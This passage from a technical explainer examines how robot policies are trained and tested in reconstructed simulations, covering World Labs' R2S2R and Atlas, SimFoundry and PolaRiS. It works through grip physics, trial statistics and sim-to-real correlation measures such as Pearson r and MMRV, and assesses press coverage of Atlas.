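The mug also needs a mass and a friction coefficient, which a depth map doesn't contain. A gripper with two fingers can hold it only if

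2 · μ · N ≥ m · g

where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the friction coefficient between finger and mug, m is the mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For a 350-gram mug and a coefficient of 0.4, each finger has to press with at least 4.3 newtons. If the real glaze is slippery and the coefficient is 0.2, the fingers need 8.6 newtons. A policy that learned to press with 5 newtons would hold the mug every time in simulation and drop it in the real kitchen.

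The drawer needs a sliding joint and the refrigerator door needs a hinge. If the simulated hinge is a distance e from the real one, then after the door has turned through an angle θ, the handle is out of place by

error = 2 · e · sin(θ / 2)

If the hinge is misplaced by 3 centimetres, the handle is 3 centimetres out of position once the door has opened 60°, which is enough for a gripper to lose its grip on it.

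Power cords are harder because they bend. Six numbers describe where a mug is and how it is turned, but a cord made of 50 short segments needs a position for each segment and values for how easily it bends and stretches.

Finally, physics engines calculate contact fastest with convex shapes, which have no hollows. One convex shape around the mug would seal its opening, so a dropped spoon would rest on top instead of falling in. Software therefore splits the mug into many convex pieces.

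*Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) generates robot training data without simulating physics. It starts from a phone scan of the objects and a single video of a person doing the task, tracks how the objects move in the video, and renders thousands of demonstrations for robots to learn from. Because the system doesn't calculate forces, a rendered gripper can lift a mug however weakly it presses. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SimFoundry* that this approach avoids the work of modelling physics but is difficult to apply to precise tasks that depend on contact.

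A simulator can also use a neural network to predict what happens. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* describes a model that generates camera images in response to a robot's actions. The model stays stable for more than 10 minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. Its developers trained policies only on demonstrations collected inside the model, then ran those policies on a real robot.

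### From a real task to a simulated one

R2S2R, the real-to-sim-to-real system that World Labs described on July 28, 2026, starts with a real task. A team records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. World Labs points out that even the robot needs measuring, because cameras and robots can differ from their specifications. If a camera points 2° away from its specified direction, a mug half a metre away appears 1.7 centimetres from its true position.

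R2S2R uses these recordings to reconstruct the task as an interactive simulation. The shape, weight and friction of the objects may be uncertain, and cables, packaging and tools deform in ways that simple models don't capture. World Labs says it combines different representations and modelling techniques depending on what matters for each task, but it doesn't say which it used for which task.

The team then checks the simulation in open loop, meaning that the real and simulated robots replay the same fixed series of movements without reacting to what they sense. The team compares the camera images, the objects' motion and the outcomes. In closed loop, a policy might hide an error in the simulation by correcting for it.

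Suppose the robot shoves the mug along the counter and the mug leaves the gripper at speed v. It slides a distance

d = v² / (2 · μ · g)

where μ is now the friction between the mug and the counter. At 0.5 metres per second, the mug slides 4.2 centimetres if the coefficient is 0.3 and 6.4 centimetres if it is 0.2, so the replay would expose a wrong value. But the mass doesn't appear in the formula. A simulated mug with twice the correct mass would pass this test, and the team would discover the mistake only by having the robot lift it. A matching replay is therefore good evidence only for the kinds of contact it includes.

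World Labs published pairs of videos from these checks. In one, a robot uses two arms to pack a box. In others, YAM arms slide, route and plug in cables, and an RB-Y1 robot routes a power cord around a refrigerator. The two-armed ALOHA robot inserts the end of an elastic cable into a hole and passes a cube from one arm to the other. The cables make these tasks unusually demanding. World Labs describes the results as closely matched but gave no measurements, such as how far apart the real and simulated objects ended up.

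Once the simulation passes, R2S2R turns one task into thousands of variations. It changes the appearance and arrangement of the objects, the clutter around them, the physics, the lighting, the robot's state and the camera's viewpoint. Varying the physics also helps with properties that nobody has measured exactly. If the team knows only that the friction coefficient between finger and mug is between 0.2 and 0.4, it can train the policy across that range to learn a grip that holds at 0.2.

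A policy can fail in these variations as often as necessary without anyone having to pick up the mug. The simulator also provides exact object positions, contact forces and what would have happened after a different action, all of which are hard to get from a real robot. World Labs looks for conditions in which the policy fails, generates more practice for them and trains again before returning to the real robot. Results from the real robot can then help improve both the simulation and the policy. The company says R2S2R works with different kinds of policies and robots, but it hasn't disclosed which learning algorithms it used, how many simulated attempts each policy needed or how much computing the training took.

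World Labs says it trained its policies with "zero real-world training data", meaning that the policies didn't learn from recordings of the real task, although the simulation was built from such recordings. The recordings included demonstrations, and World Labs doesn't say whether it also replayed these in the simulator for the policies to imitate. At the end of the same post, it makes the more cautious claim that training used "minimal" real-world data.

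### The one-hour runs

World Labs showed robots performing six tasks with policies from this process. It reported that in five of the tasks, the robot worked for one hour without intervention.

| Robot | Task | Reported run |
|---|---|---|
| RB-Y1 | Route a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms | One hour |
| YAM | Slide, route, plug in and unplug cables | One hour |
| Flexiv | Grasp test tubes and place them in tight spaces | One hour |
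| xArm | Pick markers out of clutter one at a time | One hour |
| xArm | Pick pencils out of dense clutter one at a time | One hour |
| ALOHA | Pack a box with two arms, including under changed lighting | No duration given |

The five one-hour runs involved four kinds of robot, because the xArm did two of the tasks. Renascence's *World Labs turns one real-world robot task into thousands of simulated variations* (2026), a repost of a summary by the technology outlet The Decoder, gives the number as "five different robot platforms". ALOHA would be the fifth, but World Labs reported no one-hour run for it. World Labs also overstates the runs slightly when it says in its introduction that robots operated reliably "for hours", since each run lasted one hour and only their combined time was longer.

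Working for an hour without help is a demanding test for a robot that handles cables, because each attempt leaves the cable in a slightly different position and the policy has to work from there. But World Labs gave no success rates and didn't say how many times each robot completed its task.

The number of completed cycles makes a large difference. If a robot completes n cycles in a row without failing, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

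(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A robot that needs 30 seconds per cycle completes 120 in an hour, so its failure rate is unlikely to be above 2.5%. At three minutes per cycle, it completes only 20, so the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Both calculations assume that the published hour was the only attempt, but World Labs didn't say whether earlier runs had failed.

It also isn't clear what World Labs counted as a failure when it wrote that the policies ran for extended periods "without failure or human intervention". The robot with the pencils might drop one and pick it up again, which a factory would probably accept as long as the robot kept up its pace, but it's harder for a robot to recover from dropping a test tube.

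World Labs wrote that policies trained entirely in simulation had transferred "for the first time" across diverse robots and tasks, while simulated tests also predicted the policies' performance on hardware. Both halves of the claim have precedents. In March, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that the Allen Institute for AI had trained robots entirely in simulation and that they performed real tasks without any real demonstrations. In June, Ranawaka and colleagues reported both real-world transfer and simulated tests that agreed with real ones, and cited three earlier systems that had achieved both. R2S2R's handling of flexible cables and the length of its runs are stronger grounds for calling it an advance.

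### What Atlas adds

When World Labs published the R2S2R results in July, five weeks before introducing Atlas, it didn't mention Atlas. SceniX, which developed R2S2R, had joined World Labs only a week before the results were published, so most of the work probably predates the acquisition. Yunzhu Li, who discussed the acquisition with Fei-Fei Li in a company interview, had already coauthored a 2025 paper on testing robot policies with Gaussian splats and simulated soft objects. Ranawaka and colleagues cite that paper.

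World Labs may still have used an early version of Atlas. In July it described R2S2R as combining environments "generated by world models" with simulation built around the task, though that description would also fit Marble.

In September, World Labs wrote that Atlas "aids in building" a simulation of how objects move and interact, starting from a few casual recordings. It made a stronger claim in a video caption, crediting Atlas with recreating physical interactions with rigid, jointed and deformable objects. Neither statement specifies which parts of the simulation Atlas produces. The post describes no physics engine, and none of the Atlas outputs it lists include an object's mass or hinges.

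| Part of the work | What World Labs has said |
|---|---|
| Appearance and shape of the surroundings | Atlas reconstructs them |
| Colour and depth images for the robot's cameras | Atlas generates them for navigation, but World Labs doesn't specify its role when a robot handles objects |
| Separate objects with mass, friction and joints | R2S2R simulated them in July, and Atlas's share is unstated |
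| Changes to objects, lighting and background | Users can make them once a task is simulated, but World Labs doesn't name the software |
| Policy training | R2S2R does it in simulation, and World Labs hasn't said that Atlas takes part |

It appears that Atlas provides the appearance and geometry and that technology from SceniX provides the physics and trains the policies, but World Labs hasn't confirmed this. The press has sometimes credited Atlas with the whole process. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that developers can film a space with a phone and turn it into a simulation that robots can "navigate through and interact with". Atlas has demonstrated navigation, except for the movement and collision calculations, which other software performs, but interaction also needs the physics.

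The question remained open after the public release in November. World Labs' home page lists tools for reconstructing scenes, shaping worlds, changing the lighting and converting splats to meshes, but none for adding physical properties or training a policy. The company's *Research & Insights* page has no newer post on robot training.

World Labs could measure Atlas's contribution by building the same task twice, once with Atlas and once with an ordinary phone scan, while keeping the physics and training identical. If the policy trained in the Atlas version did better on the real robot, the difference would be due to Atlas. So far the company has published no such comparison, so the one-hour runs can't count as evidence for Atlas.

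### How SimFoundry builds a scene

SimFoundry, a system from NVIDIA and several universities, does a similar job to R2S2R, but its developers published how each part works. Fei-Fei Li is one of the coauthors, through Stanford University. The system turns one video of a tabletop into a simulation:

1. It selects the first frame, estimates a depth map for it and converts the depths to a point cloud.
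2. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, lists the objects. SimFoundry cuts out one object at a time and fills in the picture behind it, so that a bowl partly hidden by the mug becomes visible to the next step.
3. Another model turns each cut-out into a complete mesh, including the unseen back, and SimFoundry aligns the mesh with the point cloud.
4. For a drawer or a door, the vision-language model identifies the moving parts and writes code that places the joints. A simulator moves the joints, and a second model watches the video and requests corrections until the motion looks right.
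5. SimFoundry creates the collision shapes and asks the vision-language model for mass and friction.
6. A physics engine separates objects that overlap and lets everything settle. SimFoundry then exports the scene to a robot simulator such as Isaac Lab.

This takes about 5 minutes per object, and a person can spend another 3 minutes correcting each result. On the project page, Ranawaka and colleagues report position errors of 6 millimetres in the easiest of three scenes and 18 millimetres in the hardest. Manual corrections reduced the errors to about 4 and 7 millimetres.

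The physics is probably the weakest part. In SimFoundry, a model guesses masses and friction values from pictures and volumes, so a mug full of sand would get the mass of an empty one. R2S2R's replay check is better in this respect because it compares the simulated object's motion with the real one's. SimFoundry also assumes that everything rests on one flat surface, and it demonstrates its method with rigid and jointed objects, not with cables.

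Because SimFoundry's parts are interchangeable, a model like Atlas could supply the depth map in the first step and the background behind the objects. SimFoundry can already build that background as splats from the same video, although removing the objects from the footage takes about 90 minutes on one graphics card. For some of their robot experiments, Ranawaka and colleagues used mesh backgrounds instead, because the splats had display errors close to the camera and took longer to render. They could make these meshes with a phone app. A better background might help a policy recognise the kitchen, but the mug, the drawer and their physics would still come from SimFoundry's other steps.

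### Simulated, real and combined training data

To create training data, a person steers the simulated robot through a task 10 to 15 times. A program called MimicGen cuts these demonstrations into pieces and recombines the pieces into many more demonstrations, with the objects in different positions. SimFoundry also varies the materials, the camera poses and, for one of the two robot platforms, the height of the table.

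That platform is DROID, which has a single Franka arm. Ranawaka and colleagues used it to train π0 and π0.5, two general-purpose policies that follow written instructions. They compared training on simulated demonstrations alone, on 50 real demonstrations per task, and on a mix of simulated and real ones. The table gives the success rates on the real robot.

| Task | Policy | Simulation only | Real only | Combined |
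|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and a cup on a plate | π0 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| | π0.5 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | π0 | 4% | 48% | 80% |
| | π0.5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| Put a cup in a bin with a lid | π0 | 0% | 20% | 76% |
| | π0.5 | 20% | 48% | 96% |

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every step, including closing the drawer or the lid. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so one attempt changes it by 4 percentage points. The project page gives slightly different numbers, such as 88% for stacking with simulated data alone, but the pattern is the same.

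Simulated data alone was enough for stacking. For the drawer and the bin, it did much worse than real data, but adding it to real data improved results substantially. With the bin, π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts after training on real data and in 24 of 25 after training on both. The combined policies were also trained on more demonstrations in total, so collecting more real ones might have produced part of the gain. But real demonstrations require a person's and a robot's time, while MimicGen can generate hundreds of simulated ones.

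These results support using simulation as a supplement in robot training, whereas World Labs argues that it can be the primary source. They don't refute World Labs, since R2S2R may have more accurate physics and uses different training. They do show why success rates are useful, because a video of the drawer task could have shown a policy with a 20% success rate putting the marker away perfectly.

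Even the "simulation only" policies on DROID relied on some real-world data, because π0 and π0.5 had already been trained on recordings of real DROID robots doing other tasks. Neither model could do the drawer or the bin task without further training. The other platform, a pair of YAM arms, is closer to World Labs' claim of zero real-world data, because Ranawaka and colleagues trained new policies for it from scratch. Their training method is closely related to the rectified flow in Atlas, but the output is arm movements.

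The team also tested whether variety helps by adding "digital cousins", which are variations on a single object, such as a pot with different handles. They compared 1,000 demonstrations on a "digital twin", an exact copy of the real object, with 1,000 divided among the twin and nine cousins. Adding the cousins raised the policy's success rate from 14% to 64% on real pots it had never encountered, and from 91% to 99% on the original pot.

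More variety didn't always bring better results. In the bin task with the original objects, real-world success was 0% with the twin alone, 45% with three cousins and 28% with nine. The policy trained on the twin alone had succeeded in 97% of its attempts in simulation.

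## Whether results in simulation predict results on real robots

A team that tested SimFoundry's twin-only bin policy only in simulation would have expected it to work on the real robot. Teams still want to do most of their testing in simulation, because training produces many checkpoints of a policy and trying each one on hardware is slow. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared nine navigation policies in a real room and in a 3D scan of it. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

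To choose between checkpoints, a team only needs the simulation to rank them correctly. Suppose two policies pick up the kitchen mug in 80% and 60% of real attempts, but in 50% and 30% of simulated ones. The simulation underestimates both success rates by 30 points but still ranks the better policy first. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) aimed for correct ranking when they introduced SIMPLER, a collection of simulated test environments, in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. World Labs agrees that simulated success rates need not match real ones exactly. But a correct ranking isn't enough for a hospital that has to know whether a robot drops fewer than one mug in a hundred.

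### The cube-handover experiment

World Labs tested whether simulation predicts real results on the task in which ALOHA passes a cube from one arm to the other. It ran each policy checkpoint in closed loop for 2,000 attempts in simulation and 100 on the real robot. In half of the attempts in each setting, the cube started inside the region covered by the last stage of the policy's training, and in the rest it started outside.

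According to World Labs, checkpoints that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, inside and outside the training region. This held across several policy architectures and training configurations. The simulation also showed when further training stopped helping. Policies failed at similar cube positions in simulation and on the real robot. In one pair of videos, a policy that normally grasps the middle of the cube grasps it near the edge and almost fails, both in simulation and in reality.

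Matching behaviour is useful evidence because a policy can get similar scores in simulation and on a real robot while behaving differently. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but the way it did so differed between the two settings.

World Labs showed its results in charts but didn't state the success rates, correlation or number of checkpoints in the text. It tested only the cube, which is rigid and much easier to simulate than the cables in the one-hour runs. The post doesn't say whether the cube policies learned from real or simulated data, which matters a great deal.

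### Which differences the trials can detect

If a policy's true success rate is p, the score from n independent attempts has a standard error of

SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 50 attempts and 1.6 for 1,000. When a team compares two policies, both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. The difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

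| Attempts per policy | Standard error | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (real, one region) | 7.1 points | 20 points |
| 100 (real, both regions) | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 (simulated, one region) | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 (simulated, both regions) | 1.1 points | 3.1 points |

Suppose one checkpoint has a true success rate of 60% and another 50%. After 50 real attempts each, the worse one will be ahead about 13% of the time. After 1,000 simulated attempts each, it would almost never be ahead, provided the simulation reproduces the true rates. More attempts reduce the effect of chance but don't correct errors in the simulation, such as a wrong friction value.

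The number of real trials therefore limits what World Labs' experiment can establish. Confirming a 4-point difference on hardware would take about 1,200 attempts per policy. With 50 or 100, World Labs could confirm that simulation separates good checkpoints from bad ones, but if simulation and the robot agreed on which of two nearly equal checkpoints was better, that could easily be luck. A steady trend across many checkpoints would be stronger evidence than a comparison of any single pair. Such a test could support World Labs' suggestion to discard weak checkpoints in simulation and run only the most promising ones on the robot.

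A team that needs the actual success rate can combine real and simulated trials. It runs some trials in matching real and simulated conditions, measures the simulation's error, and uses it to correct the average of many more simulated trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that this saved over 25% of real trials when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and over 20% when it was 0.59. These savings are worthwhile, but most real trials are still necessary.

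### Pearson correlation and MMRV

Researchers usually report two measures of agreement. If xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 if a plot of one against the other is exactly a rising straight line, and about 0 if the scores have no linear relation. It can still be 1 when every simulated score is 30 points lower than the real one.

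Li and colleagues introduced the other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), to capture how serious the ranking mistakes are:

MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |xᵢ − xⱼ| · vᵢⱼ )

Here N is the number of policies, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation gets the order of policies i and j wrong and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the worst mistake, measured by the real difference between the two policies, and then averages these differences over all policies, so the best score is zero.

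Take three policies and two simulators:

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Policy B | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Policy C | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Pearson r | | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| MMRV | | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Each simulator swaps two policies that are next to each other in the ranking. Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which differ by only 10 points in reality, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which differ by 40 points, so a team that trusted it would choose the wrong policy. A measure based on ranks alone, such as Spearman's correlation, gives both simulators a score of 0.5.

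Li and colleagues also point out that if all the policies are about equally good in reality, small random differences can change Pearson's r drastically. With very few policies, a high r can also arise by chance. To be statistically significant at the 95% level, r has to exceed 0.997 with three policies and 0.878 with five.

### SimFoundry and PolaRiS

Ranawaka and colleagues tested SimFoundry on seven tasks with up to five policies, running 25 attempts per task. The average r was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. On the three hardest tasks, real and simulated success rates differ, but the ranking stays nearly correct. Each entry gives the real rate followed by the simulated one.

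| Task | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and a cup on a plate | 100% / 34% | 100% / 64% | 40% / 0% | 0.883 | 0 |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 48% / 4% | 60% / 20% | 32% / 0% | 0.915 | 0 |
| Put a cup in a bin with a lid | 20% / 0% | 48% / 4% | 0% / 0% | 0.910 | 0.067 |

In the drawer task, π0 succeeded 12 times as often on the robot as in simulation, but the simulation still ranked all three policies in the right order. In the bin task, π0 and GR00T N1.6 both scored zero in simulation, and MMRV counts this tie as a mistake.

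None of these three correlations is statistically significant by itself. The other four tasks were easier and had five policies each, and the correlation is significant for three of them. For putting a marker in a cup, r was 0.995 and every simulated rate was within 8 points of the real one. The result is convincing because it is consistent across all seven tasks.

Some researchers pool tasks to get more data points. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of methods and tasks because rankings of four methods per task are unstable. But pooling can make a simulator seem more useful for choosing a policy than it is, because r also rises when the simulator correctly shows that some tasks are harder than others.

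A long task may need a more detailed test. When Ranawaka and colleagues started the simulated drawer task with the drawer already open, the rates rose to 52%, 76% and 36%, close to the real rates for the full task. This suggests that opening the simulated drawer was too hard. Across the three hardest tasks, starting partway through raised the average r from 0.902 to 0.951.

All these policies were trained on real robot data. Simulation scores were much worse predictors for some policies trained in SimFoundry itself. Four versions of the two-armed bin policy, trained with different numbers of object variations, scored between 97% and 98% in simulation but between 0% and 45% on the robot. The simulation scores gave no indication of which version would work best on the robot. World Labs uses R2S2R for both training and testing, so it would need to show that R2S2R also ranks policies correctly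 when they were trained in the same simulation.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, turned videos of two to five minutes into simulations, with splats for the camera images and a mesh for contact. They built replicas of six real setups and gave each policy 20 real and 50 simulated attempts per setup, with credit for partly finished tasks. The correlation (r) between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any setup was 0.81. They also tested the policies in Libero, a widely used set of hand-built simulated tasks. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95% there, although some were good and others poor on the real robot.

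To reach these correlations, the PolaRiS team trains each policy a little further before the simulated test, on a mix of 90% real data and 10% simulated data from other scenes. Jain and colleagues found that without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Ranawaka and colleagues skipped it when comparing the two systems because they wanted to test unmodified policies. In their comparison, PolaRiS's average r was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. This is a good argument for SimFoundry's convenience, but it doesn't measure how well PolaRiS works when used as its developers intended.

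Jain and colleagues also tested whether the images or the physics caused the gap between simulated and real results. When the real robot's policy received simulated images, its success fell by about 25%. When it received real images but the robot followed simulated movements, success didn't fall. Small differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects probably caused the drop. Jain and colleagues suggest that images from diffusion models could narrow the gap, which makes Atlas an interesting candidate.

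That experiment involved rigid objects, and physics probably matters more for a rope. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested policies that packed a plush toy, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a T-shaped block. Several of the researchers worked at SceniX, which makes this the closest published forerunner of World Labs' experiment. They adjusted the stiffness of the simulated rope and toy until both moved like the real ones in a video of a person handling them. They also corrected the colours of their phone scans to match the robot's cameras, and scenes that Atlas builds from phone photographs may need the same correction. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly across four types of policy, all trained only on real data and tested without PolaRiS's extra step.

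### Video models as test environments

A generative video model can replace both the graphics and the physics. It receives the robot's actions and generates what the cameras would show. A person or another model then judges whether the task succeeded.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares predictions from the video model Veo 2, adapted to an ALOHA robot with four cameras, with more than 1,600 real trials covering eight policies and five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene, such as a new tablecloth or an unfamiliar object, would hurt one policy most, with a correlation (r) of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and in one a new object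 appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

Jain and colleagues had less success with Ctrl-World, an open-source video model that often invented events when the robot touched objects and had an MMRV of 0.22. Newer models have done far better on RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories test policies on real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports an r of 0.989 for eight policies, using 100 hours of computing on an H100 chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies. However, its model received the first image and the complete list of actions, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. Predicting the outcome of known actions is easier than testing a policy in closed loop.

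Video models can also make weak policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that showed a robot completing its task after it had missed the object. According to the trend line for these models, a policy that always fails would score about 9%. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though this error was measured against a physics simulator instead of a real robot. The learned simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also scored policies slightly too high, but policies that did better in it still tended to do better in reality.

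Atlas can't do this for the mug and the drawer, because camera poses can't describe a gripper's actions, but it could provide the images for a closed-loop navigation test.

### How a simulation can mislead

Policies can learn to exploit a simulator's faults. In the simulator that Kadian and colleagues used, a robot that hit a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Policies learned to cut corners this way, and nearly all of them reached the target almost every time in simulation. On the real robot, which stopped at the first collision, success varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. It rose to 0.844 after the team turned off sliding. Image2Sim's navigation simulator allows the same sliding.

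The higher figure may be slightly too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best correlation for the same nine policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that behaves differently.

An error in simulated friction can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy grips a mug quickly but lightly and another grips it slowly but firmly. If the simulated mug has too much friction, both policies hold it, and the quick one ranks higher because it finishes more tasks in the time allowed. The real mug is more slippery, so the quick policy drops it every time and the slow one ranks higher.

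Visual errors are hardest to notice when they appear in both training and testing. Suppose a reconstruction shows the drawer handle 4 centimetres too far left and the mesh has the same error. A policy trained in that scene learns to reach too far left and passes the simulated test. A policy trained on real kitchens may reach for the handle's true position and fail. The test would then rank the first policy higher, even though it will miss the real handle.

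### What a test of Atlas would need

The launch post doesn't compare how policies perform in an Atlas scene with how the same policies perform in the real place. The cube-handover results can't show whether performance in Atlas predicts real performance, because World Labs didn't link them to Atlas. High-quality images can't show this either, because simulated performance has to be checked against paired real trials, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues.

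*WorldComposer* (2026) describes a test close to the one Atlas needs, but for a different system. It compares four types of policy on three tasks, using generated scenes that resemble real ones without copying them, and reports a correlation of r = 0.91 between simulated and real results. Atlas is meant to copy real places, so its test should be stricter and compare results in the simulated kitchen with results in the actual kitchen.

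A team could photograph the kitchen, build the scene with Atlas, and run at least five navigation policies from the same starting points in the real kitchen and in the simulation. The policies should include some trained on real data and some trained in the Atlas scene, and the team should not use any of them to tune the simulator. Besides r and MMRV, the team should report separate results for routes through photographed areas and routes through areas that Atlas filled in. It should also repeat the simulated runs in an ordinary phone scan of the kitchen, with the same physics, to test whether Atlas improves the predictions.

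The quality of the mesh is worth checking separately. When Kadian and colleagues deleted 5% of the triangles from their scanned room, the correlation between simulated and real results dropped by 23%, and converting Atlas's splats to a mesh could leave similar holes.

With 100 real runs per policy, the team could detect differences of about 14 points. Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes per run. At that rate, testing five policies would take 50 hours on the robot.

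## What early users and the press reported

For ten weeks after the launch, only World Labs and its selected partners could run Atlas. Most people who wrote about it then relied on the launch post and its videos. Their articles show what outsiders found important or doubtful, but add little evidence about how well Atlas works.

### Coverage of the launch

SiliconANGLE reported on launch day that World Labs' "real target" was accurate simulation for training robots, although robots were only part of one of the four uses the company had listed for Atlas. The outlet wrote that Atlas creates "the perfect environment for robotics developers" to test their hardware safely in almost any scenario. It also described Atlas generating camera images and depth readings while a robot handles objects, but World Labs had demonstrated only navigation.

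SiliconANGLE compared Atlas with the work of three competitors: Odyssey's interactive simulations, the planning systems of Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, and Niantic Spatial's maps. It described Atlas as one model that tries to combine all these capabilities. It was wrong to include planning, since a World Labs cofounder wrote the same day that Atlas doesn't predict a robot's actions. The article sensibly cautioned that the real test would come when ordinary users tried to repeat the company's results in complex real places.

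The technology outlet The Decoder appears to have emphasised that one model does the work of several specialised ones, with training data for robots as a further use. This is based on gen-ai.news' *World Labs unveils Atlas, a single AI model* (2026), a short summary that ran under The Decoder's headline. The summary attributes this ability to a "native 3D representation", a phrase that is easy to misread because Atlas can also generate video without building a 3D scene first.

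Rubloff, who runs a news site about Gaussian splats and related techniques, treated Atlas mainly as a new way to make splats. His article was the most careful of the launch reports. He noted that World Labs had measured every published figure itself, including the scores for competing models, and he distinguished what the company claimed from what it had demonstrated.

SiliconANGLE reported that early adopters were posting their experiments on X and that first impressions looked extremely positive. Some of the samples on X came from World Labs cofounder Ben Mildenhall, according to Rubloff. Neither Rubloff nor SiliconANGLE named any early-access partners or gave a price. No early-access partner, in robotics or any other field, appears to have published a detailed account of working with Atlas.

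### The missing physics

A September 16 column in the Chinese outlet DoNews, *Atlas用3D重建开路，世界模型进入可测量的新阶段* (2026), was both more enthusiastic and more critical. It first contrasts Atlas with OpenAI's video generator Sora, saying that Sora delivers a picture while Atlas delivers a world that a robot can enter and work in. It later takes back much of this praise, arguing that Atlas can work out where things are but not how heavy they are, how much friction they have or how they bend. Developers therefore have to connect its scenes to a separate physics engine such as MuJoCo or PhysX.

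The column is closer to the truth in its second half, where it argues that values for a cable's damping or a joint's friction can only come from real physical contact. The soft-object simulations by Zhang and colleagues support this, since they needed a video of a person handling the real rope, which still photographs couldn't have replaced.

Some of the column's technical statements have no visible source. DoNews describes how Atlas's training measures errors and says the network contains no solver for contact forces, but World Labs hasn't published the design in that detail. The column also says that Atlas generates a robot's camera images in real time. World Labs gave no speed for its robot demonstration, and it introduced the real-time version seven weeks after the column appeared. The column also wrongly calls Atlas the world's first multimodal world model. World Labs had already called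 Marble a multimodal world model in November 2025, in the title of a post that its *Research & Insights* page still lists.

### Using what the model has learned

In johnsutor's Hacker News thread, a user called teraflop questioned the idea of generating images for robots, arguing that a robot already working in a building gains nothing obvious from synthetic views of it. The robot would benefit instead from the knowledge Atlas uses to make those views, teraflop argued. If the model can recognise a floor in a photograph and extend it into a gap, it has presumably learned something about which surfaces a robot can cross. Converting its output to a point cloud and using other software to find the floors would discard much of that information.

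The comment doesn't explain how to get at this knowledge, but researchers have a standard method, called a linear probe. While a transformer processes a picture, it describes each patch with a vector h. A developer labels a few thousand patches as floor or not floor and fits the formula

P(floor) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is a list of weights and b is a single number. The network itself stays unchanged. If such a simple formula picks out floors reliably in buildings it wasn't fitted on, the vectors must already contain the information. A robot could then apply it to each patch its camera sees and mark the floor on its map, without waiting for Atlas to finish an image.

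Another reader compared the idea with vision-language-action models, which use what a language model has learned to help generate a robot's movements, and warned that these are slow. The reader who identified as a World Labs customer doubted that Atlas would truly understand that a surface is a floor. The user chriswen, who referred to Marble as "our current product", replied that Atlas was probably a great base model for the purpose.

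The suggestion is good, but it applies to a robot that is already at work. World Labs wants synthetic views for training and testing a policy beforehand, so they would still be useful. The suggestion also has a risk, since a model may extend a floor simply because floors in its training images usually continue, without having learned which surfaces will hold a robot's weight. If Atlas fills in a floor over a stairwell, a probe would probably label that as floor too. Measuring how often this happens would require a test on labelled buildings. Outsiders would need the network's vectors to run one, and none of the tools that World Labs lists on its home page provides them.

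Another reader asked whether World Labs could extend Atlas to generate actions as well as images, which would make it what the company calls a planner. Nothing about the method rules this out, since Ranawaka and colleagues trained robot policies with a technique closely related to rectified flow. But the model would have to learn from recordings that pair images with a robot's movements, and World Labs hasn't said whether it has enough of them.

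### How much explicit 3D a model needs

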